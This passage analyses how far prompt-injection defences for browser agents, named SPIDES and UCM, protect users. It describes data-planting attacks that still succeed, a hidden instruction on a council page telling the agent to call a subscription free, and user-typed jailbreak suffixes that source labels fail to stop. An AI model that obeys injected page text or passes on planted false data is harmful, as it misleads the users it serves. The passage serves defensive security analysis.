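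False data can still determine an action when injected instructions are hidden from the main model. An earlier browser defence, UCM, also hides untrusted text but lets the quarantined model pass short answers, such as numbers, to the main model. In the SPIDES tests, UCM stopped every injected instruction, but six attacks that planted false data succeeded between 43.3% and 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. SPIDES stopped these attacks by requiring the user's approval, so its protection depends on the user noticing that the data is wrong.

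The content of an answer has even less protection. SPIDES lets the agent report the quarantined model's output to the user, because the agent could hardly summarise a page otherwise. So the hidden instruction on the council page to say the subscription is free could still change the summary. The software can warn the user that the summary comes from untrusted text, but it can't check whether the subscription costs £52.

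Source labels also do little to stop a user who adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. The suffix has the same label as the rest of the message, so whether the model refuses still depends on its training. Zhang and colleagues report that no jailbreak prompt succeeded against their architecture, but they had put the prompts in text labeled as untrusted. If a user typed the same prompts, the prompts would have the user label, so the bias would not suppress them.
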